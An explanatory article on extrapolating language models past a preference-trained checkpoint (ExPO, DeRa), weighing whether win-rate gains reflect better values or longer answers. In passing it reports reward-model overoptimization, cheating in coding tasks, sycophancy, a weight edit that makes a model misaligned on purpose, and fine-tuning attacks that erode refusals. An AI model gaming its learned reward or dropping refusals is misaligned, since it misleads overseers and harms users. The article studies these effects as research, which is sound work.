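# Extrapolating past a model along the weak-to-strong difference: does it improve alignment?

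## What going past the stronger model means

Model extrapolation changes a language model's behaviour without further training. A researcher measures how a stronger model differs from a weaker one, usually an earlier saved copy of the same model, and then moves the stronger model further in the same direction. The main appeal is that if training moved a model in a good direction but stopped too soon, extrapolation might provide the rest of the improvement with very little computation. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chat models in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, calling it ExPO. For models with seven billion parameters, they needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, far too little to train such a model.

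It is harder to tell whether the result is better aligned, meaning closer to what people want from the model and to the values they want it to act on. The difference between two models can include better values, more skill, a chattier style or accidents of training, and extrapolation amplifies all of these.

### The two models and how training separates them

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding a fixed amount to one token's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed factor.

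Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then runs on into governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops. The first of those later stages is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward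 model and trains on the pairs of answers directly. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the checkpoints from before and after a stage make a natural weaker and stronger pair.

A reward model's score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases it too hard can lose coherence or drift off the topic. Preference training therefore usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The training maximizes

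average reward − β × KL divergence from the SFT model

where a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. This objective has an exact ideal solution. In it, the logarithm of the trained model's probability for an answer, minus the logarithm of the SFT model's probability for the same answer, equals the reward divided by β, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. Researchers call this log-ratio the implicit reward, because they can read off from the two models what the training rewarded.

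The penalty is also one reason to suspect that training stops short. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that it keeps models from reaching their best point, and that the reward signal is noisy and sparse because it has to pass through sampled text. Their published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), gives another reason to extrapolate: preference training typically makes small changes to the weights and adds no new knowledge. If that is right, the models before and after preference training should differ mostly in behaviour, though they may also differ in how well they use what they already know.

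### The formula

Every method in this family follows one pattern:

result = stronger + α × (stronger − weaker)

The bracket is the difference between the two models, and α (alpha) is how many multiples of it one goes past the stronger model, so α = 0 gives the stronger model itself. Zheng and colleagues write the formula this way. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measure from the weaker model instead and use λ (lambda), where λ = 1 + α. Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate, or blend the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate. Liu and colleagues also showed that if a model has reached the ideal solution above, extrapolating its log-probabilities gives the model that the same training would have produced with the weaker penalty β/λ. This equivalence is exact for whole answers but approximate when one applies it token by token.

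The formula can be applied to several kinds of quantity. Subtracting the weights of two networks number by number requires that they share an architecture, and it yields a single new model that takes no more compute to run than the old one. Combining the two models' logits at every token doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, as Liu and colleagues note. This also works for models of different sizes, as in contrastive decoding, which compares the logits of a large model and a small one. The weaker logits can even come from an early layer of the stronger model, so only one network is needed. The extrapolated logits can also serve as a target for training a student model, which then runs alone.

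A value of α does not carry over from one of these uses to another. Logits determine the probabilities directly, so the effect of a step in logits is easy to calculate. Weights act through many layers of nonlinear computation, so a step of the same nominal size can have a much larger or smaller effect. The argument for extrapolating weights covers only small steps. If quality was still rising along the line from weaker to stronger when training ended, a small further step along that line should raise it again.

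"Weak-to-strong" also refers to a different line of research, weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on a weak model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Extrapolation takes no labels from the weaker model and uses it only as a point to move away from.

### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The weaker model gives them equal odds. The stronger model gives A a probability of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Extrapolation adds log-odds, which multiplies the odds. The step from the weaker model to the stronger one multiplied the odds by 4. Half a step more (α = 0.5) multiplies them by the square root of 4, which is 2, and a full step more multiplies them by 4 again.

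| α | λ | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the weaker model) | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| −0.5 (interpolation) | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| 0 (the stronger model) | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |

The formula does not account for whether A is the better answer. If A is a falsehood that training happened to favour, its probability still rises to 94.1%. Zheng and colleagues warn that their own method can also amplify spurious features of the training, such as a habit of writing longer answers.

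Extrapolation can also overturn the stronger model's choice. If the weaker model gives A 10% and the stronger gives it 30%, both favour B, but the odds of A have risen almost fourfold. At α = 1 they rise fourfold again, to about 1.65 to 1, and A wins with 62%. This helps if training was partway through correcting a mistake, but hurts if 30% was already too high. The same arithmetic applies to rare tokens in a real vocabulary of many thousands. A token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand gains another factor of 100 at α = 1, ending near one in a hundred before the probabilities are rescaled. A few such tokens can spoil a long answer, even at a value of α that improves a single choice.

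### Telling values from capability

Showing that extrapolation improves alignment requires evidence that the weak and strong models differ in values and that the gain is not just added skill. Researchers can test this by checking whether behaviour on value-laden questions changes while skill stays the same, whether the change holds on unfamiliar prompts, and whether extrapolating in the opposite direction reverses it.

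In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe a workable method for the check on value-laden questions. They count a prompt as value-laden if it calls for a normative judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" rather than "What is the current immigration rate?" They put 550 such questions on 11 topics to successive checkpoints, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between two checkpoints. They also ran ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on their fine-tuned models and saw no loss, so a drop in skill does not explain the drifts.

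Bhatia and colleagues' results help show which pairs of models are worth extrapolating. SFT on a set of real chatbot conversations raised the neutral stance on immigration by 0.38 in a small Llama model, and most of that shift came in the first tenth of training. Preference training on two popular datasets did much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since support on climate change rose by 0.27 under one algorithm, SimPO. They say the effect was small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in verbosity, tone or writing style and seldom in stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite stances, DPO shifted support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, barely moved it, probably because of the KL penalty. So the difference across an ordinary preference-training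 stage may be mostly style, with some values mixed in, and the proportions depend on the data and the algorithm.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of safety behaviour in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through all the later training stages. The scores were very close on alignment dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating in a coding task. The team does not extend the claim to other model families. Where the claim holds, the later stages add little measured safety behaviour for extrapolation to amplify.

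A change in values should also carry over to new subjects. An α chosen for its score on one set of prompts may suit only those prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested seriously for transfer, although they used ordinary training rather than extrapolation. They gave 5% of a reinforcement learning run to conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and compared the model with a baseline that had the same amount of compute. The model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations. The gain was statistically significant on 30, and there were statistically significant losses on three. In a stricter version, the added conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests for deception and for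 cheating in code. Passing a test like this would be much stronger evidence that extrapolation had changed a model's values than a high score on familiar chat prompts.

Reversing a weight change tests whether its direction is responsible for its effect. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction, which lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%. In the terms used above, the toxic model is the weaker of the pair, the original is the stronger, and the edit extrapolates past the original.

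Their controls matter as much as the main result. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random direction of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Training the model to do worse on toxic text removed toxic output altogether, but perplexity went above ten billion, which means the model had stopped producing language. Without the perplexity figure, that model would have looked like the safest one.

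The size of a reversed step matters too. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tested image-recognition models using directions transferred from one model to another. A reversed step of α = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the task to be removed and by at most 1.7 points on two control tasks. At α = 1, the drops were 35.2 points and at most 6.7 points. Beyond that, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel, so the edit was only damaging the model. A reversal is good evidence for a value direction when the targeted behaviour changes much faster than everything else.

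### Why a win rate is not enough

Much of the evidence on extrapolation comes as a win rate, the share of prompts on which a second language model, the judge, picks one model's answer over another's. A win rate combines everything the judge responds to into one number, so even with a flawless judge it wouldn't show whether answers won because they were more honest, had correct arithmetic or had tidier headings.

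Real judges add their own preferences. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four judges for an overall verdict and for separate scores on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Style correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, correctness at 0.881 and safety at 0.727. The separate scores overlap, so these correlations alone don't establish that style drives the verdict. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered one strong model's answers and had a judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

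Those judges are now old, and studies of newer ones conflict on whether they favour longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), all 21 judges showed a negligible bias towards longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), all five language-model judges from that year had a verbosity bias, although their position bias had almost disappeared. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that differences between model families are part of the reason: three judges favoured padded answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. An extrapolated model that writes longer answers can therefore gain with one judge and lose with another without any change in its values.

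## Extrapolating the weights of chat models trained on preferences

ExPO applies an older technique, task arithmetic, to chat models. Ilharco and colleagues used task arithmetic to make GPT-2 less toxic. They define a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the pretrained model it started from. One can also add task vectors to a model, separately or together.

Task vectors combine well. When Ilharco and colleagues added the vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With the vectors for all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%. They also built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. They started with the vector for judging sentiment in Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector for plain Yelp text and one for plain Amazon text. This raised a small T5 model's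 accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on Yelp labels. So a difference in weights can transfer something useful from one model to another, though the gain here was modest.

ExPO uses the vector that runs from the SFT checkpoint to the model after preference training, and goes further along it.

### The formula and the argument for it

Write θ₀ for the weights of the SFT checkpoint and θ₁ for the weights after preference training. For weights, the extrapolation formula becomes

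θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The same α applies to every weight. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation, since some parts of a network may tolerate a longer step than others.

Their argument that θ₂ should be better uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats a smooth curve as a straight line over a short distance. Let ω(θ) be how well a model with weights θ satisfies people's preferences. Nobody can write ω down, but suppose it varies smoothly with the weights. Close to the SFT checkpoint, moving λ times the difference then changes quality in proportion to λ:

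ω(θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)) ≈ ω(θ₀) + λ × slope

At λ = 1 the left side is the quality of the preference-trained model, so the slope is roughly ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀), the improvement that training brought. Putting λ = 1 + α into the same line gives

ω(θ₂) ≈ ω(θ₁) + α × (ω(θ₁) − ω(θ₀))

Under this approximation, extending the weight change from preference training by half adds half as much improvement again. The argument assumes that preference training did improve the model and that the whole distance from θ₀ to θ₂ is short enough for quality to change roughly linearly. The point where quality starts to fall must be found by trial, because a linear approximation has no peak.

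Zheng and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the distance is short. In Hugging Face's open chat model zephyr-7b-dpo, preference training moved the weights a total of 0.0357, while SFT had moved them 0.9882, about 28 times as far. They also blended several preference-trained models with their SFT checkpoints. The blends wrote fluent text, and two reward models scored them between the two originals, with higher scores for blends closer to the preference-trained model. This supports a roughly straight line between the two models, but extrapolation relies on that line continuing past the preference-trained model.

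To choose α, Zheng and colleagues generate answers to 1,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with preference labels from GPT-4. They try several values and keep the one whose answers get the highest average score from an outside reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. For finished models, the values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

### Stopping training early

In the controlled experiments, Zheng and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of zephyr-7b-dpo and ran DPO on UltraFeedback for 10%, 20% and 40% of the full 478 steps. They extrapolated these three models and the fully trained one. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The raw win rate is not adjusted for answer length, while the length-controlled win rate estimates what the raw rate would be if both models' answers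 were equally long.

| Share of training steps | Best α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 5.9% → 17.9% | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6% → 22.7% | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1% → 17.7% | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7% → 18.0% | 17.3% → 20.2% |

Extrapolation raised the score of the model with 20% of the training from 12.9% to 21.3%. The fully trained model scored lower, both without extrapolation (17.3%) and with it. The shorter training run and the search for α together took about 3 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with about 12 hours for full training.

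The best α falls steeply as training goes on, largely because the difference between the initial and trained weights grows. If weights moved at a steady pace, extrapolating with α = 8 after a tenth of the steps would bring them nine-tenths of the way to the fully trained model. Real training is less regular, but a large α after a short run can still change the weights only modestly.

These runs also allow a rough check of the straight-line argument, using the reward model's score in place of ω. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the SFT checkpoint scored 3.42 and the model with 20% of the training scored 4.70, a gain of 1.28. At an α of 2.5, a straight line would give a further gain of 2.5 × 1.28 = 3.20, but the actual gain was 2.25. The same calculation for the other runs gives 4.40 at 10% of the training (actual 2.60), 1.18 at 40% (actual 0.98) and 0.82 at full training (actual 0.36). Extrapolation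 therefore achieved between 44% and 83% of the straight-line gain, so the curve is already bending at the best α.

Beyond that point, quality can drop abruptly. For the model given 40% of the training, α = 0.5 was the best value, but α = 0.6 scored worse than no extrapolation. For the model given 20%, α = 3 still helped, but α = 4 made the model worse. When Zheng and colleagues set α much too high, the models produced gibberish or answers that never ended. Reusing an α from another model, even a closely related one, is therefore risky.

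Training for longer did not have the same effect as extrapolating. Zheng and colleagues retrained the 20% model with different settings and measured reward on the 1,000 UltraFeedback instructions. With the default settings, extrapolation raised the score from 4.37 to 6.08. Training on the data twice raised the score before extrapolation to 4.93, but extrapolation then added only 0.13, and after three passes it added nothing. With a different training algorithm, AdaGrad, the model learned so slowly that it scored only 3.42, but extrapolating with α = 15 raised this to 6.25, the highest score in the comparison. The score before extrapolation was therefore a poor guide to the score afterwards. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose α on the same 1,000 instructions.

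### Twelve finished models

Partly trained models have obvious room to improve, but Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated twelve open models that their developers had already finished training, with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The Zephyr and Tulu models were trained with DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. Snorkel and the Llama 3 model went through several rounds of DPO. The Starling and InternLM2 models were trained with online RLHF, which scores new answers that the model generates during training. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10.

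| Model | α | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7% → 10.6% | 10.0% → 13.6% | 0.02 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 0.1 | 10.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.04 |
| tulu2-7b | 0.5 | 8.5% → 11.5% | 10.2% → 11.7% | 0.03 |
| tulu2-13b | 0.5 | 11.2% → 15.6% | 15.5% → 17.6% | 0.26 |
| tulu2-70b | 0.5 | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% | 0.24 |
| snorkel-7b-iter | 0.3 | 24.7% → 28.8% | 24.0% → 26.4% | 0.07 |
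| llama3-8b-iter | 0.3 | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% | 0.37 |
| starling-7b-alpha | 0.2 | 15.0% → 18.2% | 18.3% → 19.5% | 0.09 |
| starling-7b-beta | 0.5 | 26.6% → 29.6% | 25.8% → 26.4% | 0.08 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.5 | 3.8% → 5.2% | 4.0% → 4.3% | 0.08 |
| internlm2-7b | 0.5 | 20.5% → 28.1% | 18.3% → 22.7% | 0.08 |
| internlm2-20b | 0.5 | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% | 0.13 |

Every model improved on every measure. The largest gains were 10.1 points in the raw win rate, 4.5 points in the length-controlled win rate and 0.37 on MT-Bench. An earlier version of the paper reported a largest MT-Bench gain of 0.66, for internlm2-7b, which started at 7.14. The published version gives that model's starting score as 7.72, which reduces its gain to 0.08.

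Typical gains are smaller. The length-controlled win rate rose by 2.1 points on average, and eight of the twelve models gained less than 0.1 on MT-Bench. With 805 instructions, the sampling error of a win rate near 20% is roughly 1.4 points, so a gain of 0.3 or 0.7 points for a single model could easily be chance. But all twelve models gained, which is much less likely to be chance. Seven of the models did best at α = 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger α might have improved them further.

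The result does not depend on one training method. Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated models that other researchers had trained with seven further preference algorithms, each from a Mistral and a Llama 3 starting point. Extrapolation raised the reward in 13 of the 14 cases, by between 0.02 and 0.71. The exception was the Mistral model trained with KTO. They again measured the reward on the same instructions they used to choose α from five values, so a gain as small as 0.02 could result from that selection alone.

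All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024. Anyone who wants to extrapolate a newer model should first check how far its later training moved the weights, because a long training run may violate the assumption that this change is small.

### Why answer length matters so much

On average, the twelve models gained 4.4 points in raw win rate and 2.1 points in length-controlled win rate. For internlm2-20b, the gains were 10.1 and 2.4 points. The raw gains are larger because extrapolated models write longer answers and the judge favours length.

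The lengthening starts in the UltraFeedback training data, where preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. DPO learns this tendency along with the other differences between preferred and rejected answers, and extrapolation amplifies it. On the 1,000 UltraFeedback instructions, extrapolation raised the average answer length of the model with 20% of the training from 294 tokens to 567. The model with 40% of the training gained less reward per added token. At an α of only 0.5, its answers grew from 407 tokens to 594, but its reward rose by 0.50, compared with 1.71 for the model with 20%.

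Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily length alone can shift the raw rate. They told one version of GPT-4 to be as concise as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate was 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

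log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term captures how good the tested model is overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off for large differences. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled rate. In the GPT-4 test, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also correlated better with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena (0.98 instead of 0.94).

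In the controlled runs, the model with 20% of the training had a raw rate below its length-controlled rate before extrapolation (8.6% against 12.9%), as one would expect if its answers were shorter than the baseline's. Afterwards the raw rate was the higher of the two (22.7% against 21.3%), which suggests that its answers had grown longer. So length accounts for a good part of the 14.1-point raw gain, but the length-controlled gain of 8.4 points is too large to dismiss.

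But the correction is incomplete. When Dubois and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible, its length-controlled rate rose from 25.3% to 30.3%, a larger gain than any of the twelve finished models got from extrapolation. More detail may sometimes make an answer better, but asking for it doesn't change Claude's values.

The regression also needs enough overlap in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a model's chances of winning requires both short and long answers from that model. AlpacaEval does not check for this. If nearly all of a model's answers are long, the regression can't easily separate the effect of their length from the quality of the model. An extrapolated model whose answers have doubled in length may have this problem.

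Zheng and colleagues directly tested whether a bias towards length undermines extrapolation. They sorted the training pairs so that the model first saw those in which the preferred answer was longest compared with the rejected one. After 10% of the steps, this model wrote 770 tokens per answer and its reward was 4.62, while a model trained on randomly ordered pairs wrote 262 tokens and scored 3.59. Extrapolation raised the biased model's reward only to 4.69, at α = 0.2, but raised the other model's to 5.82, at α = 8. With 40% of the steps in sorted order, extrapolation didn't help at any α.

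This experiment supports their explanation for the surprisingly good result at 20% of training. A model trained for longer has more time to pick up superficial habits such as writing long answers, which turn the difference between the models away from real improvement. The experiment also casts doubt on how they choose α. The reward model scored the long-winded model much higher than the ordinary one after the same number of steps. If the reward model favors length, choosing the α with the highest reward will tend to make answers longer.

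### Pairs that failed

Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its SFT version usually didn't improve the model and sometimes made it collapse. Some of these models could not end an answer, and others printed formatting markers in the wrong places. Zheng and colleagues suspect that SFT changes the weights too much, since it uses more steps and a higher learning rate. SFT also teaches the model new things, such as the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Amplifying these makes little sense, because a model that already ends its answers at the right point doesn't benefit from a stronger tendency to end them.

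This failure matters for alignment because Bhatia et al. and Google DeepMind found that SFT shaped a model's values and safety behaviour more than the later stages of training did. If other models are similar, the stage where ExPO works changes values less than SFT does.

Extrapolation failed on Storm-7B even though the model had gone through preference training. Its developers had run three rounds of DPO guided by a reward model, but the extrapolated model collapsed severely even at α = 0.1, the smallest step in the search. Zheng and colleagues think Storm-7B had probably overfitted to its reward model, learning quirks of the scoring rather than what people want. For models that have changed a lot in training, they suggest using intermediate checkpoints to find a better direction.

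The straight-line argument does not support extrapolating from a pair of models unless the stronger one was trained from the weaker one. Models from different teams may behave alike and still have very different weights, especially if they started from different pretrained models, because networks can store the same ability in different places. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's then gives a large difference with no clear meaning, even when the architectures match.

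### Honesty, refusals and harm

The main results don't directly involve human judgement. In the controlled runs, GPT-4 labelled the training data, a reward model picked α, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers. The gains carry over from the UltraFeedback instructions to those of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so they don't come only from tuning α to one set of prompts. But these are all general chat prompts, and none of them tests values separately.

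Of the tests they ran, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring values. It is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They ran it together with five tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the controlled runs, DPO raised the TruthfulQA score and lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Extrapolation amplified both changes. These side effects were usually smaller in the twelve finished models.

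The drop in mathematics rules out the idea that extrapolation makes a model more capable across the board. Some of the drop may come from the test format, because Zheng and colleagues gave these questions without the chat template that the models were trained with. The TruthfulQA gain is encouraging but hard to interpret. A model can score better because it has become more careful about repeating falsehoods, or because it has learned which answers sound careful. The score is also weak evidence of whether a model would deceive a user when it had something to gain. Zheng and colleagues did not test refusals or responses to harmful requests.

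Reversing the step helps only a little here. In blends of the SFT and preference-trained models, reward falls as the weights move back towards the SFT checkpoint, so the direction does affect whatever the reward model measures. To learn whether it also affects honesty, someone would have to question models at several points along the line about honesty.

Researchers can make the comparison cleaner by building a pair of models that differ mainly in one value. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* does this with two small fine-tuning runs, one that teaches a behaviour and one that teaches its opposite. Subtracting one weight change from the other cancels much of what the runs share, such as the format of the examples. The paper uses the resulting direction to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and also to make a model misaligned on purpose. *Geometry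 of Values* (2026) takes a similar approach to swapping a model's stance between two competing values. Its fine-tuned models took the intended side on more than 98% of synthetic test questions and more than 90% of questions written by people. Combining weight differences then swapped the stance with little extra computation, including on the human-written questions. Weight differences can therefore carry values when the training data put them there, but UltraFeedback's preference labels cover general answer quality, so the ExPO difference is a much less specific mixture.

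Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested the safety of extrapolated models directly. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the difference between their two models includes safety by design. They asked whether extrapolation would make the model's refusals survive further fine-tuning, which often weakens them even when the new training data are harmless. They measured the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o mini gave the model's answer the worst possible safety rating.

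Their method extrapolates only part of the difference. It splits each matrix of weight changes into components, ordered by size, and amplifies the largest few. Six were enough to reproduce the trained model's refusals. At α = 1.25, this made the refusals much more durable:

| Later fine-tuning | Harmful answers without extrapolation | Harmful answers with extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
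| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| 10 examples teaching total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |

The result for total obedience is shaky because it averages three runs that came out at 12%, 38% and 77%. At α = 0.5, the same method raised the share of harmful answers to 97.6%. A second Llama model, trained on about a third as much safety data, also became more vulnerable to this attack after extrapolation, although it became more resistant to the two other kinds of fine-tuning that Perin and colleagues tried.

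They also extrapolated the full difference, which is essentially ExPO. Against the obedience attack, this cut harmful answers from 84.3% to 51% at α = 0.5, but the benefit was gone by α = 0.75. These experiments test whether safety training lasts. They can't show whether extrapolation makes an unattacked model refuse more harmful requests, because the trained model already gave almost no harmful answers before the attacks.

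The gain in durability came with losses in helpfulness and factuality. On a scale from 1 to 5, amplifying the six largest components at α = 1.25 lowered the trained model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79, and amplifying the full difference by the same amount lowered it to 1.53. Factuality fell from 2.50 to 2.33 and 1.93, respectively. At α = 1 on the full difference, the model answered a request for help with identity fraud with the single word "No". At α = 1.25, it answered harmful requests with strings of nonsense. Perin and colleagues left that model out of their safety comparison, where nonsense would not have received the worst rating.

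## Amplifying the preference-training change in output probabilities

Extrapolating weights relies on a straight-line approximation, and developers have to search to find where it stops working. Extrapolating output probabilities has an exact interpretation, which Liu and colleagues used to design decoding-time realignment (DeRa), a method applied while a model generates text. The strength of the KL penalty, β, has a large effect on how a preference-trained model turns out, and finding a good value normally means training a new model for each candidate. To avoid this retraining, DeRa lets a developer train one model and use it to approximate those that other values of β would produce.

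### The same reward under a weaker penalty

Write S(y) for the SFT model's probability of giving the whole answer y to some prompt, A(y) for the preference-trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. If training has reached the ideal solution, then

A(y) = S(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Dividing by S(y) leaves the ratio between the two models:

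A(y)/S(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Raising both sides to the power λ and multiplying by S(y) gives

S(y) × (A(y)/S(y))^λ = S(y) × exp(r(y)/(β/λ)) / Z^λ

The right-hand side has the same form as the ideal solution, with β/λ in place of β. The factor Z^λ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 cancels it. The reweighted SFT model is therefore exactly the model that ideal training would have produced with the penalty β/λ. The penalty is half as strong at λ = 2 (α = 1) and a fifth as strong at λ = 5.

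Extrapolation doesn't change the reward r(y), so it adds no information about what people want. It only optimizes the learned reward under a weaker constraint. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the extrapolated model will sound even more confident.

Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but a weaker version of the result still holds. Any trained model is the exact optimum for its implicit reward, β × log(A(y)/S(y)), so extrapolation always strengthens that reward. The implicit reward may differ from the one the developers intended, because training can stop early or teach accidental habits.

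### How a longer step overshoots

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The SFT model gives a poor answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% and a padded one 1%. The padded answer is worse than the good one, but the reward model scores it higher because it is longer. The ratios A(y)/S(y) are proportional to 1, 4 and 10, respectively. At any λ, each answer's probability is its SFT probability times its ratio to the power λ, rescaled so that the three sum to 1. At λ = 2, the weights are 70 × 1, 29 × 16 and 1 × 100, so the good answer's probability is 464/634, or 73%.

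| λ | α | Poor answer | Good answer | Padded answer | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1 | 11% | 73% | 16% | 1.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 2% | 63% | 34% | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 42% | 57% | 1.90 |

The last column gives each answer's reward in multiples of β, with the poor answer's reward set to zero. The good answer's reward is then log 4, or 1.39, and the padded answer's is log 10, or 2.30. As λ increases, an answer gains probability only while its reward is above the current average. The average passes 1.39 just after λ = 2, and from then on the good answer loses probability to the padded one.

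Someone testing the preference-trained model would see the padded answer only once in twenty tries and might reasonably ignore it. By λ = 4 it is the most common answer, and the average learned reward is the highest in the table. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an answer that starts at 2% probability has the highest reward and the lowest true quality.

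A flawed reward does not always cause this. If the padded answer's ratio were 3 instead of 10, the good answer would have the highest learned reward and its share would rise towards 100%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing its score does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they give a bad answer the highest learned reward, even if the SFT model almost never gives that answer.

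### Overoptimization of reward models

The table is a small case of reward-model overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges as the "gold" standard of quality. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

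Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed two simple curves, where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy:

- For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: d × (a − b × d)
- For reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

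Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL distance, the gold score was about the same for every penalty. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller distance, much like stopping early. If that holds generally, weakening the penalty through extrapolation is like resuming a stopped training run, which helps only if the gold score had not yet peaked. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

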